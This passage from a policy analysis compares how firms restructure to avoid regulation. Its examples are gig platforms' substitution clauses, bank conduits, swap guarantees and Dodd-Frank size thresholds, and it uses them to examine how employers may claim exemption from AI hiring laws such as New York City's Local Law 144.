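In a 2007 judgment that the UK Supreme Court has quoted, Mr Justice Elias warned that "armies of lawyers will simply place substitution clauses" in contracts as a matter of form. Such a clause has no effect if nobody seriously expects the worker to send a substitute, but if it reflects what might realistically happen, the right counts even if no one has used it.

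| Case | Freedom claimed | In practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoclenz (2011), car cleaners | Send a substitute, refuse work | Everyone understood that they would turn up and do the work themselves | Workers |
| Pimlico Plumbers (2018) | Swap jobs | Only with other Pimlico operatives, who had the same heavy obligations | Worker |
| Uber (2021) | Decline trips | The app logged off drivers who declined too many | Workers |
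| Deliveroo (2023) | Send a substitute, decline orders | Few sent substitutes, and Deliveroo penalised nobody for doing so | No employment relationship |

The courts asked whether a person could realistically use a freedom such as sending a substitute, whether the company got in the way, and whether the freedom affected how the work was done. Deliveroo's riders satisfied the courts on these points even though most had no use for a substitute, so how often workers used the freedom was not decisive.

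By giving riders a genuine right to send substitutes, Deliveroo gave up some control over who delivered its customers' food, but it probably lost little because few riders used the right. Riders who never sent a substitute were in the same legal position as the one who did it for profit, so the union could not compel Deliveroo to bargain for any of them. In 2022, however, Deliveroo voluntarily agreed to negotiate riders' pay with a different union, the GMB.

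### When the state wanted to know the substitute

More people later used the substitution clause than the committee had found. The University of Birmingham's *Crackdown on 'illegal work'*, based on research with migrant riders, describes working through someone else's account as widespread. Substitution let some migrant riders do work they could not get in their own name. Ibrahim, a Sudanese migrant who had come to Britain as a care worker, turned to a borrowed account after the Home Office revoked his employer's licence and he could not find another sponsor within 60 days.

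Deliveroo, Just Eat and Uber Eats agreed to check substitutes' right to work from 2024. The law has covered these arrangements directly since 1 October 2026. *Right to work compliance expands beyond employees* (Malik, Moncrieff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rules on illegal working extend to gig workers and any substitutes they use, without making them employees or workers under employment law. Bevan Brittan's *Right to work reforms* adds that a company cannot leave the check to the rider who sends the substitute. A company that follows the Home Office's code is protected from civil penalties if someone turns out to be working illegally, according to Business Quarter's *Right to Work rules change for employers* (2026).

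One fact that helped Deliveroo in court was that it neither policed substitution nor knew who the substitutes were, and the new checks make that less true. Malik and colleagues advise companies to consider what the checks mean for their workers' status. Platforms can argue that the law requires the checks, but this may not help them much, because in Uber the Court gave full weight to controls that licensing law had required. However, a rider who may send anyone with a right to work in Britain still does not have to do the job personally.

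James Farrar, one of the two drivers in the Uber case, thinks platforms keep "fictitious substitution arrangements" only to defeat employment status claims, since people with a right to work could sign up themselves (reported in The Grocer). His argument explains why platforms would want a substitution clause better than it explains why riders use it. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation opened on 14 October, proposes to reform employment status. According to Law360's *UK Seeks To Make Worker Status Harder To Deny*, the changes are expected to make it harder for companies to argue that workers are self-employed.

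### California: a stricter test and a ballot

California's Supreme Court made self-employment much harder to establish in its 2018 Dynamex judgment. Under its "ABC test", a person who works for a business is an employee unless the business proves all three of the following:

- (A) The person is free from the business's control, both under the contract and in fact.
- (B) The work is outside the usual course of the business.
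- (C) The person has an independently established trade or business of the same kind.

Careful contract drafting does little to help a company meet part B. A shop that hires a plumber can meet it, but a ride-hailing company that engages drivers has to argue that it is not in the business of giving rides. The Dynamex decision applied the test only to California's wage orders. Assembly Bill 5 (AB5) extended it to most of the state's employment law from January 2020 but exempted many occupations, and legislators soon added more.

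In response, Uber changed its app in early 2020 to show Californian drivers more about a trip before they accepted it and to let them set their own prices as a multiple of its usual fare. These changes gave drivers more independence, so the law had some of its intended effect even though Uber did not make them employees. A court ordered Uber and Lyft to reclassify their drivers that August, but the order was on hold while the companies appealed.

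Alexander and Tippett, drawing on the legal scholar Tim Wu, write that a firm facing a costly rule can evade it, practice avoision or get it changed, and that each response can substitute for the others. The platforms now set out to change the rule. They spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, a ballot measure that classifies app-based drivers as independent contractors if the company does not set their hours, require them to accept particular jobs or stop them working elsewhere. Voters approved it in November 2020 with about 59% of the vote. Uber had let drivers set prices and see trip information while it needed to pass a test for classifying them as contractors. In 2021, with that classification secure, it withdrew the price-setting feature and cut back the trip information.

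Proposition 22 gave drivers some benefits in return, including a guarantee of 120% of the minimum wage. But the guarantee covers only "engaged time", from accepting a job to completing it. The guarantee was $16.80 per engaged hour in 2021, based on the $14 minimum wage for large employers. A driver who spent a third of their logged-in time waiting for jobs was therefore guaranteed $11.20 per logged-in hour, plus a mileage allowance.

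A trial judge struck down Proposition 22 in 2021, an appeal court reinstated most of it in 2023, and California's Supreme Court upheld it in July 2024. By then, the court was deciding whether voters could remove drivers from the state's workers' compensation system, which the constitution puts under the legislature's control. It did not have to decide whether drivers were employees in substance, because voters had already classified them as self-employed.

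### Spain: the law and Glovo

Spain's Supreme Court ruled in September 2020 that a rider for the delivery platform Glovo was an employee. A "rider law" followed in August 2021. It presumes that delivery riders are employees if a platform manages their work through an algorithm, and it entitles staff representatives to information about how algorithms affect working conditions.

Platforms responded differently to the same law. Just Eat signed a collective agreement with unions, and Deliveroo left the country. Glovo hired some couriers but kept most riders self-employed under a revised model that let them log in when they liked and adjust their prices. It argued that these riders were now truly independent. The labour inspectorate disagreed and fined the company €79 million in September 2022 and another €57 million in January 2023.

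Glovo contested the sanctions and kept treating its workers as self-employed. Its owner, Delivery Hero, announced a switch to employment only in December 2024, the day before Glovo's co-founder Oscar Pierre was due to appear before a criminal judge in Barcelona. By then, Spain had made it a crime to keep workers on false self-employed terms after an official order or sanction. Delivery Hero expected the change to reduce its 2025 operating profit by about €100 million. If self-employment had saved a similar amount each year, the two fines together cost less than a year and a half of savings. This estimate is rough, and Glovo also faced claims for unpaid social security contributions. Still, the timing suggests that personal criminal liability influenced the decision more than the fines did, though Glovo said the change was meant to provide legal certainty.

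### Effects on workers and firms

The best-known evidence that drivers benefit from flexible hours comes from Chen, Chevalier, Rossi and Oehlsen (2019), who used hourly data on Uber drivers in the United States. They estimated how much drivers gained from being able to change their hours as their circumstances changed, and found that the gain was more than twice as large as under less flexible arrangements. Oehlsen worked for Uber, which supplied the data, but the finding is plausible because a driver whose child falls ill, for example, can stay offline.

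Using interviews and observation, Das Acevedo (2018) found in *Unbundling Freedom in the Sharing Economy* that gig workers sometimes value contractor status because they associate it with freedom from interference. Critics of gig work are concerned with a different kind of freedom, that of not being at the mercy of someone with power over them. A driver who chooses every shift has the first kind but still lacks the second if the platform can cut the fare at will.

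The law also allows people to work flexible hours without being self-employed. Deliveroo told the committee that it could not keep its riders' complete flexibility if they became workers, but Uber's British drivers could still choose their hours after Uber began treating them as workers in 2021. The study of American drivers therefore measures what drivers would lose if a platform introduced shifts, but it does not show that worker status forces a platform to introduce them.

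However, reclassification can reduce work. Palagashvili and colleagues (2024), at the market-oriented Mercatus Center, compared occupations covered by AB5 with similar ones elsewhere. They found that self-employment fell by about 10.5% in affected occupations and total employment by about 4.4%. If businesses had simply turned contractors into employees, total employment should not have fallen. The pandemic began two months after AB5 took effect, which makes any such comparison difficult. Proposition 22 also soon exempted drivers from the law, so the result is better evidence about other freelancers than about platforms. Still, it suggests that a broad test can hurt people who were independent all along.

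### The EU Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, combines a presumption of employment with rules on algorithms. The presumption applies if facts indicate that a platform directs and controls a person's work, and a platform that disagrees has to prove otherwise. Under the European Commission's 2021 proposal, meeting any two of five common indicators would have triggered the presumption. The final text instead refers to national law and practice, taking account of the Court of Justice's case law, so the presumption may be much easier to trigger in one country than in another.

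The directive also covers people who work for a platform through another company. A platform might have its riders sign with a small fleet operator, as Uber Eats did in Spain, and then argue that it employs none of them. States must ensure that people who work through such intermediaries have the same level of protection as those who contract with the platform directly. Where appropriate, this includes making the platform and the intermediary jointly liable.

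The directive's rules on algorithms apply to systems that "take or support" decisions with a significant effect on the people doing the work, so they cover software even when a person makes the final decision. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, Uber could argue that its deactivations were not solely automated because staff had reviewed them. The directive also requires that a person take any decision to suspend or close an account, and that those who oversee the systems have the authority to override them and protection from dismissal for doing so.

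Most of these rules also cover self-employed people, so a platform gains less from having its workers classified that way. The AI Act's employment category also includes access to self-employment and the allocation of tasks in work-related relationships, so a delivery platform cannot take its task-allocation system out of the high-risk category by calling its riders contractors.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to transpose the directive into national law. It is still unclear how many of the 27 met the deadline, and the Commission does not seem to have published a count in the first days after it. Late transposition affects riders because a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. Until their state transposes it, riders can ask a court to interpret existing law in line with the directive, but they generally cannot rely on the new presumption against the platform.

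### The substitute and the reviewer

On paper, a substitution clause lets a worker send someone else, and a nominal reviewer can overrule the machine. In both cases, the firm relies on that freedom to stay outside a rule. The "human veneer" that Yew and colleagues predict for AI would work the same way.

The British tests apply fairly well to the employer with 10,000 applicants. If its manual allows recruiters to overrule any score but everyone understands that they won't, the recruiters are in a similar position to the car cleaners in Autoclenz. If a manager questions recruiters whenever they override a score but not when they accept it, the pressure resembles Uber's ten-minute lockout. An authority could look for both in the employer's instructions and records, without deciding how often a good recruiter should disagree with the software.

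The Deliveroo case fits less well, and following it could be a mistake. Suppose the recruiters can overrule the score without penalty but almost never do, because reading every file would take 500 hours. By the committee's reasoning, their power might be genuine. But a rider who never sends a substitute is leaving their own freedom unused, while a rejected applicant has no such freedom and gains nothing from a recruiter's power to open a file if nobody opens it. A court that asks only whether the reviewer could have intervened would therefore accept too much, and it also has to ask whether anyone looked at the applicant's file.

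## What happened when banks restructured around financial rules?

Banks have restructured around rules for much longer than gig platforms, and they report most of their positions as amounts of money. One can therefore check fairly precisely whether a restructuring reduced a risk or only moved it where the law did not count it.

Victor Fleischer's well-known article *Regulatory Arbitrage* describes how firms exploit the difference between a deal's economic substance and its regulatory treatment, according to the abstract on TaxProf Blog (Fleischer, 2010). *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) draws a similar contrast. A bank that sells a loan but promises to buy it back at full price changes its legal position while keeping the risk that the borrower will default. Selling the loan outright is not regulatory arbitrage, because the bank no longer bears that risk.

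Fleischer also argued that legal, professional, ethical and political constraints, along with transaction costs, limit regulatory arbitrage (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage*, 2019). The earlier inequality for when restructuring is worthwhile includes transaction costs and fines, but not a lawyer's reluctance to approve an arrangement or a legislature's reaction to it.

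### Conduits with a bank's guarantee

Capital rules require a bank to fund part of its assets with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Before the 2007 financial crisis, a bank had to hold capital equal to 8% of the value of an ordinary corporate loan. Shareholders expect a higher return than lenders do, so a bank saves money by holding less capital.

Many banks restructured around financial rules by setting up conduits, separate companies whose only business was to buy and hold financial assets. A conduit typically bought assets that matured in three to five years. It paid for them with asset-backed commercial paper, short-term debt that it had to repay and reissue every few weeks. Money market funds bought the paper largely because the sponsoring bank guaranteed it.

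The capital requirement depended on the type of guarantee. Under a credit guarantee, the bank had to pay off the paper whatever happened to the assets, so regulators treated the assets as if the bank still held them. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank had to pay only if the assets were not in default. US regulators assumed that liquidity guarantees covered temporary cash shortages rather than bad loans, and they required no capital for those of up to a year. From 30 September 2004, *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004), a joint rule of the OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS, required banks to count $10 of every $100 guaranteed this way as a loan.

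The table shows what US rules required for $100 of ordinary corporate loans.

| How the bank held the loans | Amount that counted | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | $100 | $8.00 |
| Conduit with a credit guarantee | $100 | $8.00 |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee over one year | $50 | $4.00 |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee up to one year, from September 2004 | $10 | $0.80 |
| The same, before September 2004 | $0 | $0.00 |

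Each requirement was a fifth as large for securities with the highest credit rating, so under the 2004 rule a short-term liquidity guarantee reduced the requirement from $1.60 to $0.16.

In practice, liquidity guarantees covered bad loans too. Banks defined default by measures that changed slowly, such as the share of borrowers behind on their payments, but the median maturity of outstanding paper was only 28 days. Investors who heard bad news could stop buying new paper and collect on the old long before the assets were legally in default. If the loans were worth $90 by then, the bank still had to pay $100, and it had set aside 80 cents to cover the $10 loss.

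### Who bore the losses

Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied the 938 conduits that the rating agency Moody's tracked between 2001 and 2009. Asset-backed commercial paper in circulation doubled from $650 billion at the start of 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007, when it exceeded the stock of US Treasury bills. At the start of 2007, liquidity guarantees covered 61% of it, credit guarantees covered 13%, and the rest had weaker guarantees.

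Banks with less equity relative to their assets sponsored more conduits with liquidity guarantees. They did not sponsor more conduits with credit guarantees, which gave investors almost the same protection but did not reduce the capital that regulators required. This is good evidence that banks chose liquidity guarantees in order to hold less capital.

Conduits also earned too little to justify holding capital against their assets. Acharya and colleagues estimate a profit of about 10 cents a year on $100 of assets, whereas holding $8 of capital would have cost about 40 cents. The profit estimate relies on reports from two banks and assumes no running costs, but including those costs would only lower it.

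On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas halted withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities, and investors began to refuse new conduit paper. The conduits had left most of the risk with the banks. By the end of 2008, no investor with a credit or liquidity guarantee had lost anything, and only 2.5% of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted. The actual losses on the assets are not public. Assuming that the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value, Acharya and colleagues estimated that banks lost $68 billion to $204 billion and investors lost $1.7 billion to $5.2 billion. At both ends of that range, banks bore more than 97% of the total.

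Sachsen Landesbank, a German regional bank, would have needed about 80% more capital if it had held its conduits' assets directly. The authorities had to rescue it eight days after the run began. The 30 largest sponsors together would have needed about $69 billion more, or 6% of their existing capital. The full capital requirement would not have covered every possible loss, but Acharya and colleagues argue that it would probably have discouraged banks from setting up conduits.

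### How the rules on conduits changed

Regulators had a chance to act before the crisis, when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron had hidden debt in companies built much like conduits. In 2003 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets US accounting rules, responded with a functional test. Whoever bore most of such a company's risks or rewards had to consolidate it, which meant including its assets and debts in their own accounts.

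The banking regulators (the OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS) then removed much of the effect on capital by letting banks leave consolidated conduits out of the risk-based calculation, temporarily from October 2003 and permanently from July 2004. They reasoned that a sponsor's risk was usually limited to the support it had promised. That is a fair argument if banks must hold enough capital against that promise. The regulators had proposed to count 20% of a short-term liquidity guarantee in the calculation, but they settled on 10% after seven commenters objected that past losses were low. Those losses were a poor guide to what would happen in a run on the whole market, when the guarantees would matter most.

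A separate rule, the leverage ratio, compared a bank's capital with all its consolidated assets, which still included conduits. Banks kept conduits out of the ratio by selling "expected loss notes". The buyer took on a conduit's expected loss, which is the probability of default multiplied by the loss if default occurs. Defaults had been rare, so this figure was tiny. One industry group put the notes at about 0.1% of conduit assets. On $100 of assets, an outsider might cover the first 10 cents of losses and the bank nearly everything beyond that. Yet the bank could treat the outsider as bearing most of the risk and leave the conduit out of its accounts. Citibank restructured conduits with about $93 billion of paper this way and kept less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

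The accounting test addressed the right question but relied on average loss, which is a poor guide to a risk that consists mostly of rare, very large losses.

In June 2009 the accounting board changed to a test based mainly on control. The banking regulators (the OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS) followed with *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2010), which ended the exclusion for conduits. They also gave themselves the power to treat a company as consolidated for capital purposes when the accounting rules did not require it, in proportion to the bank's actual risk. This power works somewhat like a general anti-avoidance rule limited to one kind of structure. Banks warned that the change would reduce lending and favour foreign competitors, and many asked for at least three years to adjust. The regulators replied that the comments lacked adequate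 empirical analysis, and allowed a two-quarter delay followed by a two-quarter phase-in.

The 2010 rule cannot have caused much of the decline in conduits, because the paper outstanding had already fallen to $833 billion by December 2007. Spain and Portugal provide better evidence. Both required the same capital for conduit assets as for assets held directly, and their banks sponsored no conduits. Two countries are a small sample, but we would expect this absence if conduits lost money at the full capital requirement.

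### Swaps without a parent's guarantee

In a swap, two parties agree to exchange payments, for example a fixed rate of interest for a variable one. Swaps helped bring down several large financial firms in 2008. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 therefore required dealers to report their swaps and to trade the most common kinds on open electronic platforms. The law covered overseas business only if that business had a "direct and significant connection" with US commerce or an effect on it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had to decide which foreign affiliates of US banks met that condition.

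Under the CFTC's 2013 swap guidance, foreign affiliates without a parent's guarantee faced less scrutiny than guaranteed affiliates or foreign branches, according to American Banker's *Bank Moves to Avoid Overseas Swap Rules Watched by Treasury*. When the CFTC began drafting, guarantees were a sensible way to identify the affiliates that could harm a US bank, because parents guaranteed virtually all their affiliates' swaps. But Levinson (2015) reports in *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation* that a footnote limited the term "guarantee" to "explicit" promises of financial support. A bank could therefore escape most of the rules by removing the explicit guarantee from its contracts.

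A derivatives lawyer estimated that by mid-2014 the five largest US banks had changed "hundreds of thousands" of contracts. Madigan's *100% not guaranteed* describes one bank that removed the guarantees from swaps between its London affiliate and about 20 foreign dealers. Accounts differ on whether the banks had planned these changes. A former bank official told Levinson that the banks' main lobbyist, Edward Rosen, had raised the idea on a call in 2012, while the guidance was still in draft. Rosen said it came up only after the guidance was final.

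US banks' monthly trading in one large market, euro interest rate swaps between dealers, appeared to fall from more than $1 trillion in January 2013 to $125 billion by August 2014. Levinson calls these figures misleading, because the banks were trading as actively as before, but their London affiliates' trades now appeared in the data as European banks' trades. The apparent fall of nearly 90% therefore shows that trades were reclassified, and we can infer very little from it about risk.

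The banks' trade association, SIFMA, argued that ending the guarantees made the US financial system safer and that regulators should encourage it. The argument holds legally, since the parent no longer owes the client anything if the affiliate fails. But a parent may still rescue an affiliate to protect its own reputation. In December 2007 Citigroup took on $49 billion of assets from investment vehicles that it had no contractual duty to support. Such rescues are not certain, and about 17% of the commercial paper from vehicles of that type ended in default.

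Swap prices also suggest that clients expected the parents to help. Levinson reports that the premiums clients paid hardly changed when they lost the parents' guarantees, although clients who could now claim only against the affiliate should have wanted compensation for the added risk. Clients' weak bargaining power may explain part of this, since JP Morgan told one hedge fund to sign the new contract or find another bank.

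The industry also had commercial reasons for the change. *Summer Reading* (2015), a reply from the swap dealers' association ISDA, explains that non-US clients often prefer a local counterparty to avoid following two sets of rules, and that the trades remain regulated. Bank executives added that European trading venues were turning US banks away to avoid the CFTC's jurisdiction. These reasons are plausible, but they are reasons to be outside the US rules, so they are consistent with calling the change regulatory arbitrage.

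The CFTC later made the guarantee less important. Its 2016 rule on collateral for swaps also covers foreign dealers whose accounts a US parent consolidates, and a bank cannot avoid consolidation by editing a swap contract. In 2020 the CFTC added a broader category, the "significant risk subsidiary", for foreign subsidiaries that make up a large enough part of a US group with more than $50 billion in assets. However, this category excludes subsidiaries that the Federal Reserve supervises as part of a US bank holding company, which leaves out most of the affiliates whose guarantees had disappeared. Except under the collateral rule, their parents probably still gain from not guaranteeing them.

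### Staying below $10 billion or $50 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act also used fixed size thresholds. A bank with more than $10 billion in assets faced examinations by a new consumer protection agency, a cap on debit card fees and annual stress tests. Above $50 billion, it also had to meet stricter capital and liquidity requirements and plan for its own failure. Labonte and Perkins (2021), in *Over the Line*, consider such thresholds objective and transparent but warn of "cliff" effects, since one extra dollar of assets can trigger a set of new duties. Revenue and compute thresholds for AI developers have the same strengths and weakness.

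Two studies by Federal Reserve economists compared the number of banks around the thresholds before and after the Act. *Fear of $10 Billion* (Liberty Street Economics, 2016) examined banks with assets of $9 billion to $11 billion. *Effects of fixed nominal thresholds for enhanced supervision* (Hou and Warusawitharana, 2018) compared the number of banks up to 20% below each threshold with the number up to 20% above it.

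| Measure | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Share of observations between $9 billion and $11 billion that were below $10 billion | 48% | 77% |
| Share of banks just below $10 billion that crossed and stayed above for a year | 15% | 7% |
| Banks just below $10 billion for each bank just above | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Banks just below $50 billion for each bank just above | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Banks just below $25 billion for each bank just above (no threshold) | 1.4 | 1.4 |

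A general shift in bank sizes is an unlikely explanation, because the ratio at $25 billion did not change. The evidence at $50 billion is much weaker, because Hou and Warusawitharana had on average only 3.4 banks below that line and 1.8 above it. Liberty Street Economics also found too few banks near $50 billion to draw a conclusion.

Research on individual banks' growth mostly supports the view that banks avoid crossing size thresholds, although some of the evidence looks more like delay. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below a threshold grew more slowly. *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* reports that banks slowed down as they approached $10 billion in assets, then sped up as they crossed it, mainly through acquisitions. Because crossing brings fixed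 costs, a bank that has to pay them has good reason to cross by a wide margin. However, Hou and Warusawitharana cite a study of the debit fee cap in which banks did not strategically avoid the threshold and passed the cost on to customers through higher account fees.

The clearest evidence of causation is that banks' behavior changed when the thresholds did. In 2018 and 2019, Congress and the regulators replaced the $50 billion threshold with new ones, including $100 billion and $250 billion. According to the Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026), banks then clustered less below $50 billion and crossed that line about twice as often. They began to cluster below $100 billion and, less clearly, below $250 billion. The samples are again small, and the Cleveland Fed notes that pandemic deposits and inflation also pushed banks over the new thresholds.

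*Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) uses the clustering to estimate what the rules cost, since a bank will give up more growth to avoid a more expensive rule. The estimated cost is 0.41% of annual profits at the $10 billion threshold and a further 0.11% at $50 billion, or about $4.2 million a year for a bank with $50 billion in assets. Banks' own estimates were usually much higher. Alvero and colleagues suspect that banks inflated them to win lighter rules, which is a reason to be somewhat cautious about industry estimates of AI compliance costs too.

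Staying small differs from using a guaranteed conduit because a bank with $9.9 billion in assets really is smaller. Liberty Street Economics suggests that discouraging growth may be a useful effect of a threshold if regulators worry about banks that are too big to fail. That argument fits the higher thresholds better, since few people consider a $10 billion bank a danger to the financial system.

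### Which fixes worked, and where the activity went

The rules that required capital for retained risk seem to have worked best of those compared here. A bank in Spain had nothing to gain from calling its guarantee a liquidity guarantee, because it had to hold capital against the conduit's assets whatever the guarantee was called. The 2004 US rule also required capital for the guarantee, but it counted only a tenth of the guarantee's value, which left most of the incentive in place.

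Consolidation tests are harder to avoid than tests based on a contract term, because a bank usually has to give up control or profits to change its accounts. But they still depend on what the accounting rule measures, as the expected loss notes showed.

Activity-based rules apply to what a bank does rather than how large it is. The US market risk rule, for example, covers a bank whose trading positions reach either $1 billion or 10% of its total assets, and regulators can extend it to others. Because either threshold is enough, a bank with $1 billion in trading positions is covered however much the rest of its business grows, and a small bank is covered if its trading positions are large relative to its assets. But in late 2017 all 30 banks under the rule exceeded $1 billion, so none was covered by the 10% threshold alone.

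All these rules apply mainly to banks, so activities can move to non-banks. The Congressional Research Service's *The $50 Billion Threshold in the Dodd-Frank Act* raised the possibility that stricter rules for large banks could increase risk if dangerous activities moved to less regulated institutions. Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru (2018) found that the share of US home loans made by non-bank lenders nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015, and attributed roughly 60% of that growth to regulation. These lenders do not take deposits, so their failure threatens fewer savers, but borrowers still depend on them for credit.

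### When arbitrage corrects a bad rule

Some scholars think regulatory arbitrage can improve the law. Beylin (2020) quotes O'Hara and Ribstein's argument that firms able to choose their legal regime may push the law towards efficiency, because inefficient regimes then govern fewer transactions. Cauble (2017), in *Exploiting Regulatory Inconsistencies*, argues more narrowly that inconsistency between regimes is not necessarily a problem. A firm may issue an instrument that counts as debt for tax and as equity for capital rules, but the two regimes have different purposes, so each may have good reason for its own classification.

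This defence partly fits the $50 billion threshold, which applied much the same rules to a regional lender as to a bank many times its size. The clustering below the threshold gave Congress some evidence that the rules were costly to banks, but clustering does not measure what a rule protects. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, was under the lighter rules when it failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the changes had impeded effective supervision.

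O'Hara and Ribstein's argument is most convincing when the parties who choose a regime also bear the consequences. Two companies that choose Delaware law for their contract mostly affect each other. Taxpayers had no say when banks set up conduits, but they later paid for some of the rescues. Job applicants are in a similar position, because they have no say in how a vendor classifies its software.

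### Limits of the comparison with AI

The capital example works because a guarantee has a face value. Economists could count the banks just below $10 billion because banks report their assets to supervisors every quarter. Influence over a decision has no agreed unit, and employers do not routinely report it. Researchers can measure how much an applicant's chance of an interview changes with the score, but it is unclear how to add up those changes across applicants. For example, moving 10,000 people's chances by five percentage points each may be better or worse than deciding 500 cases outright.

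Failures are also easier to see in banking. The run of August 2007 revealed within weeks which banks had kept their conduits' risk. When a recruiter rejects an applicant without opening their file, the applicant usually never finds out, and no market price falls.

An agreed unit would help, but firms could still exploit a badly chosen one, as they did with expected loss. Suppose an employer has 10,000 applicants. A score has no effect on the 9,000 who are clearly qualified or clearly unqualified, but it completely decides the other 1,000 cases. The employer could truthfully report that the score's average influence is 10%.

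## How common is category avoidance in AI, and how can it be measured?

A company that decides an AI law does not apply to it usually reports nothing, unlike a bank near a size threshold. If an employer in New York City has no bias audit on its website, it might not use a hiring tool, might be breaking the law, or might have concluded that its tool is exempt. Job applicants and researchers cannot tell from the website which explanation is correct.

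That makes it very hard to estimate how common category avoidance is. The most useful evidence comes from two American sources. One is research on New York City's hiring law, which lets employers treat themselves as exempt without telling anyone. The other is federal agencies' lists of their AI systems, which record at least some of the exemptions the agencies claim.

### What 155 students found in New York

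*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined how many employers publish the bias audits and candidate notices that Local Law 144 requires. In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents from 391 employers, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students acted as job seekers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, but did not apply for jobs. The researchers checked the students' findings, and emails to the employers turned up two more audits.

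In total they found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (5%) had published an audit and 12 (4%) a notice.

The researchers call the situation of the other employers "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether they comply. They give seven possible reasons for finding nothing:

- The employer does not use a hiring tool of this kind.
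- It uses one but does not know about the law.
- It uses one and has decided that the law does not cover it.
- It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor.
- It has commissioned an audit and is withholding the result.
- It sends candidates the notice by email or post.
- It has published the documents where job seekers are unlikely to find them.

An employer is claiming an exemption only if it has decided that its tool is not covered, and it may be right. An employer that withholds an audit is breaking the law, and auditors reported having such clients. The published audits also look suspiciously good. They mostly report impact ratios, which divide a group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, and only 9 of the 386 published ratios were that low. An employer with a bad result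 has a reason to hide it, because a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more than the maximum fine, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. This is the closest figure to a direct count of claimed exemptions, but some of the 23 may not use such tools, and 26 volunteers are a poor sample. One employer said that it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. This is a real redesign, because applicants in New York no longer receive a score. A few employers told applicants on their websites that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which is not enough to put an employer outside the law.

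### How many employers might have relied on an exemption?

The study's figures allow a rough calculation. Let u be the share of employers that use a tool the law might cover, and e the share of users without a published audit that had decided they were exempt. If all 14 employers with a published audit use such a tool, the share of employers relying on an exemption is

(u − 5%) × e

Wright and colleagues know of no reliable figure for u, although surveys suggest that AI is widespread in hiring. The values below are therefore assumptions.

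| Employers using a tool (u) | e = 25% | e = 50% | e = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 40% | 9% | 17% | 31% |
| 70% | 16% | 32% | 58% |

The 14 audits are consistent with anything from almost no reliance on exemptions to reliance by more than half of all employers. Knowing u would narrow that range a lot, and a survey could probably measure it, since an employer reveals little by saying that it uses hiring software. Finding e would be harder. Even if we knew both, we would not know how many employers wrongly treated themselves as exempt, because an employer whose recruiters give the score little weight really is outside the law.

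### What auditors and the state comptroller saw

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 people who worked on audits under the law. They conclude that industry lobbying narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered their own tools exempt. One interviewee said the definition "creates huge loopholes", and several said it left too much open to interpretation.

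These interviews are good evidence of how employers come to treat themselves as exempt, but not of how many do. Auditors mostly meet employers that have at least considered an audit, and auditors would sell more audits under a broader law.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces Local Law 144, covering July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurately it reviewed compliance (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

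*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the city had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while state auditors found 17 potential cases among the same companies. If each case concerned a different company, the rate of non-compliance was 3% by the city's count and 53% by the auditors'. If all 17 cases were real, the city detected only about 6% of violations, even among companies it had reviewed. This is an unusually direct estimate of p, the probability of detection in the earlier inequality, but it comes from a very small sample.

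According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, which is much the same problem the students had. The auditors' 17 cases do not show how common avoidance is either, because a company with a potential violation may have ignored the law or may have thought itself exempt.

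The city agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so later figures may differ. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still presented the audit to employers as one of three developments to watch in workplace AI regulation. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. If the study also records which employers use them, it could supply the missing figure for u.

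### Federal agencies and the "principal basis" test

US federal agencies have to publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. These inventories are useful because they include some claimed exemptions, with reasons, although agencies are not firms and do not face fines. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the rules in a memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

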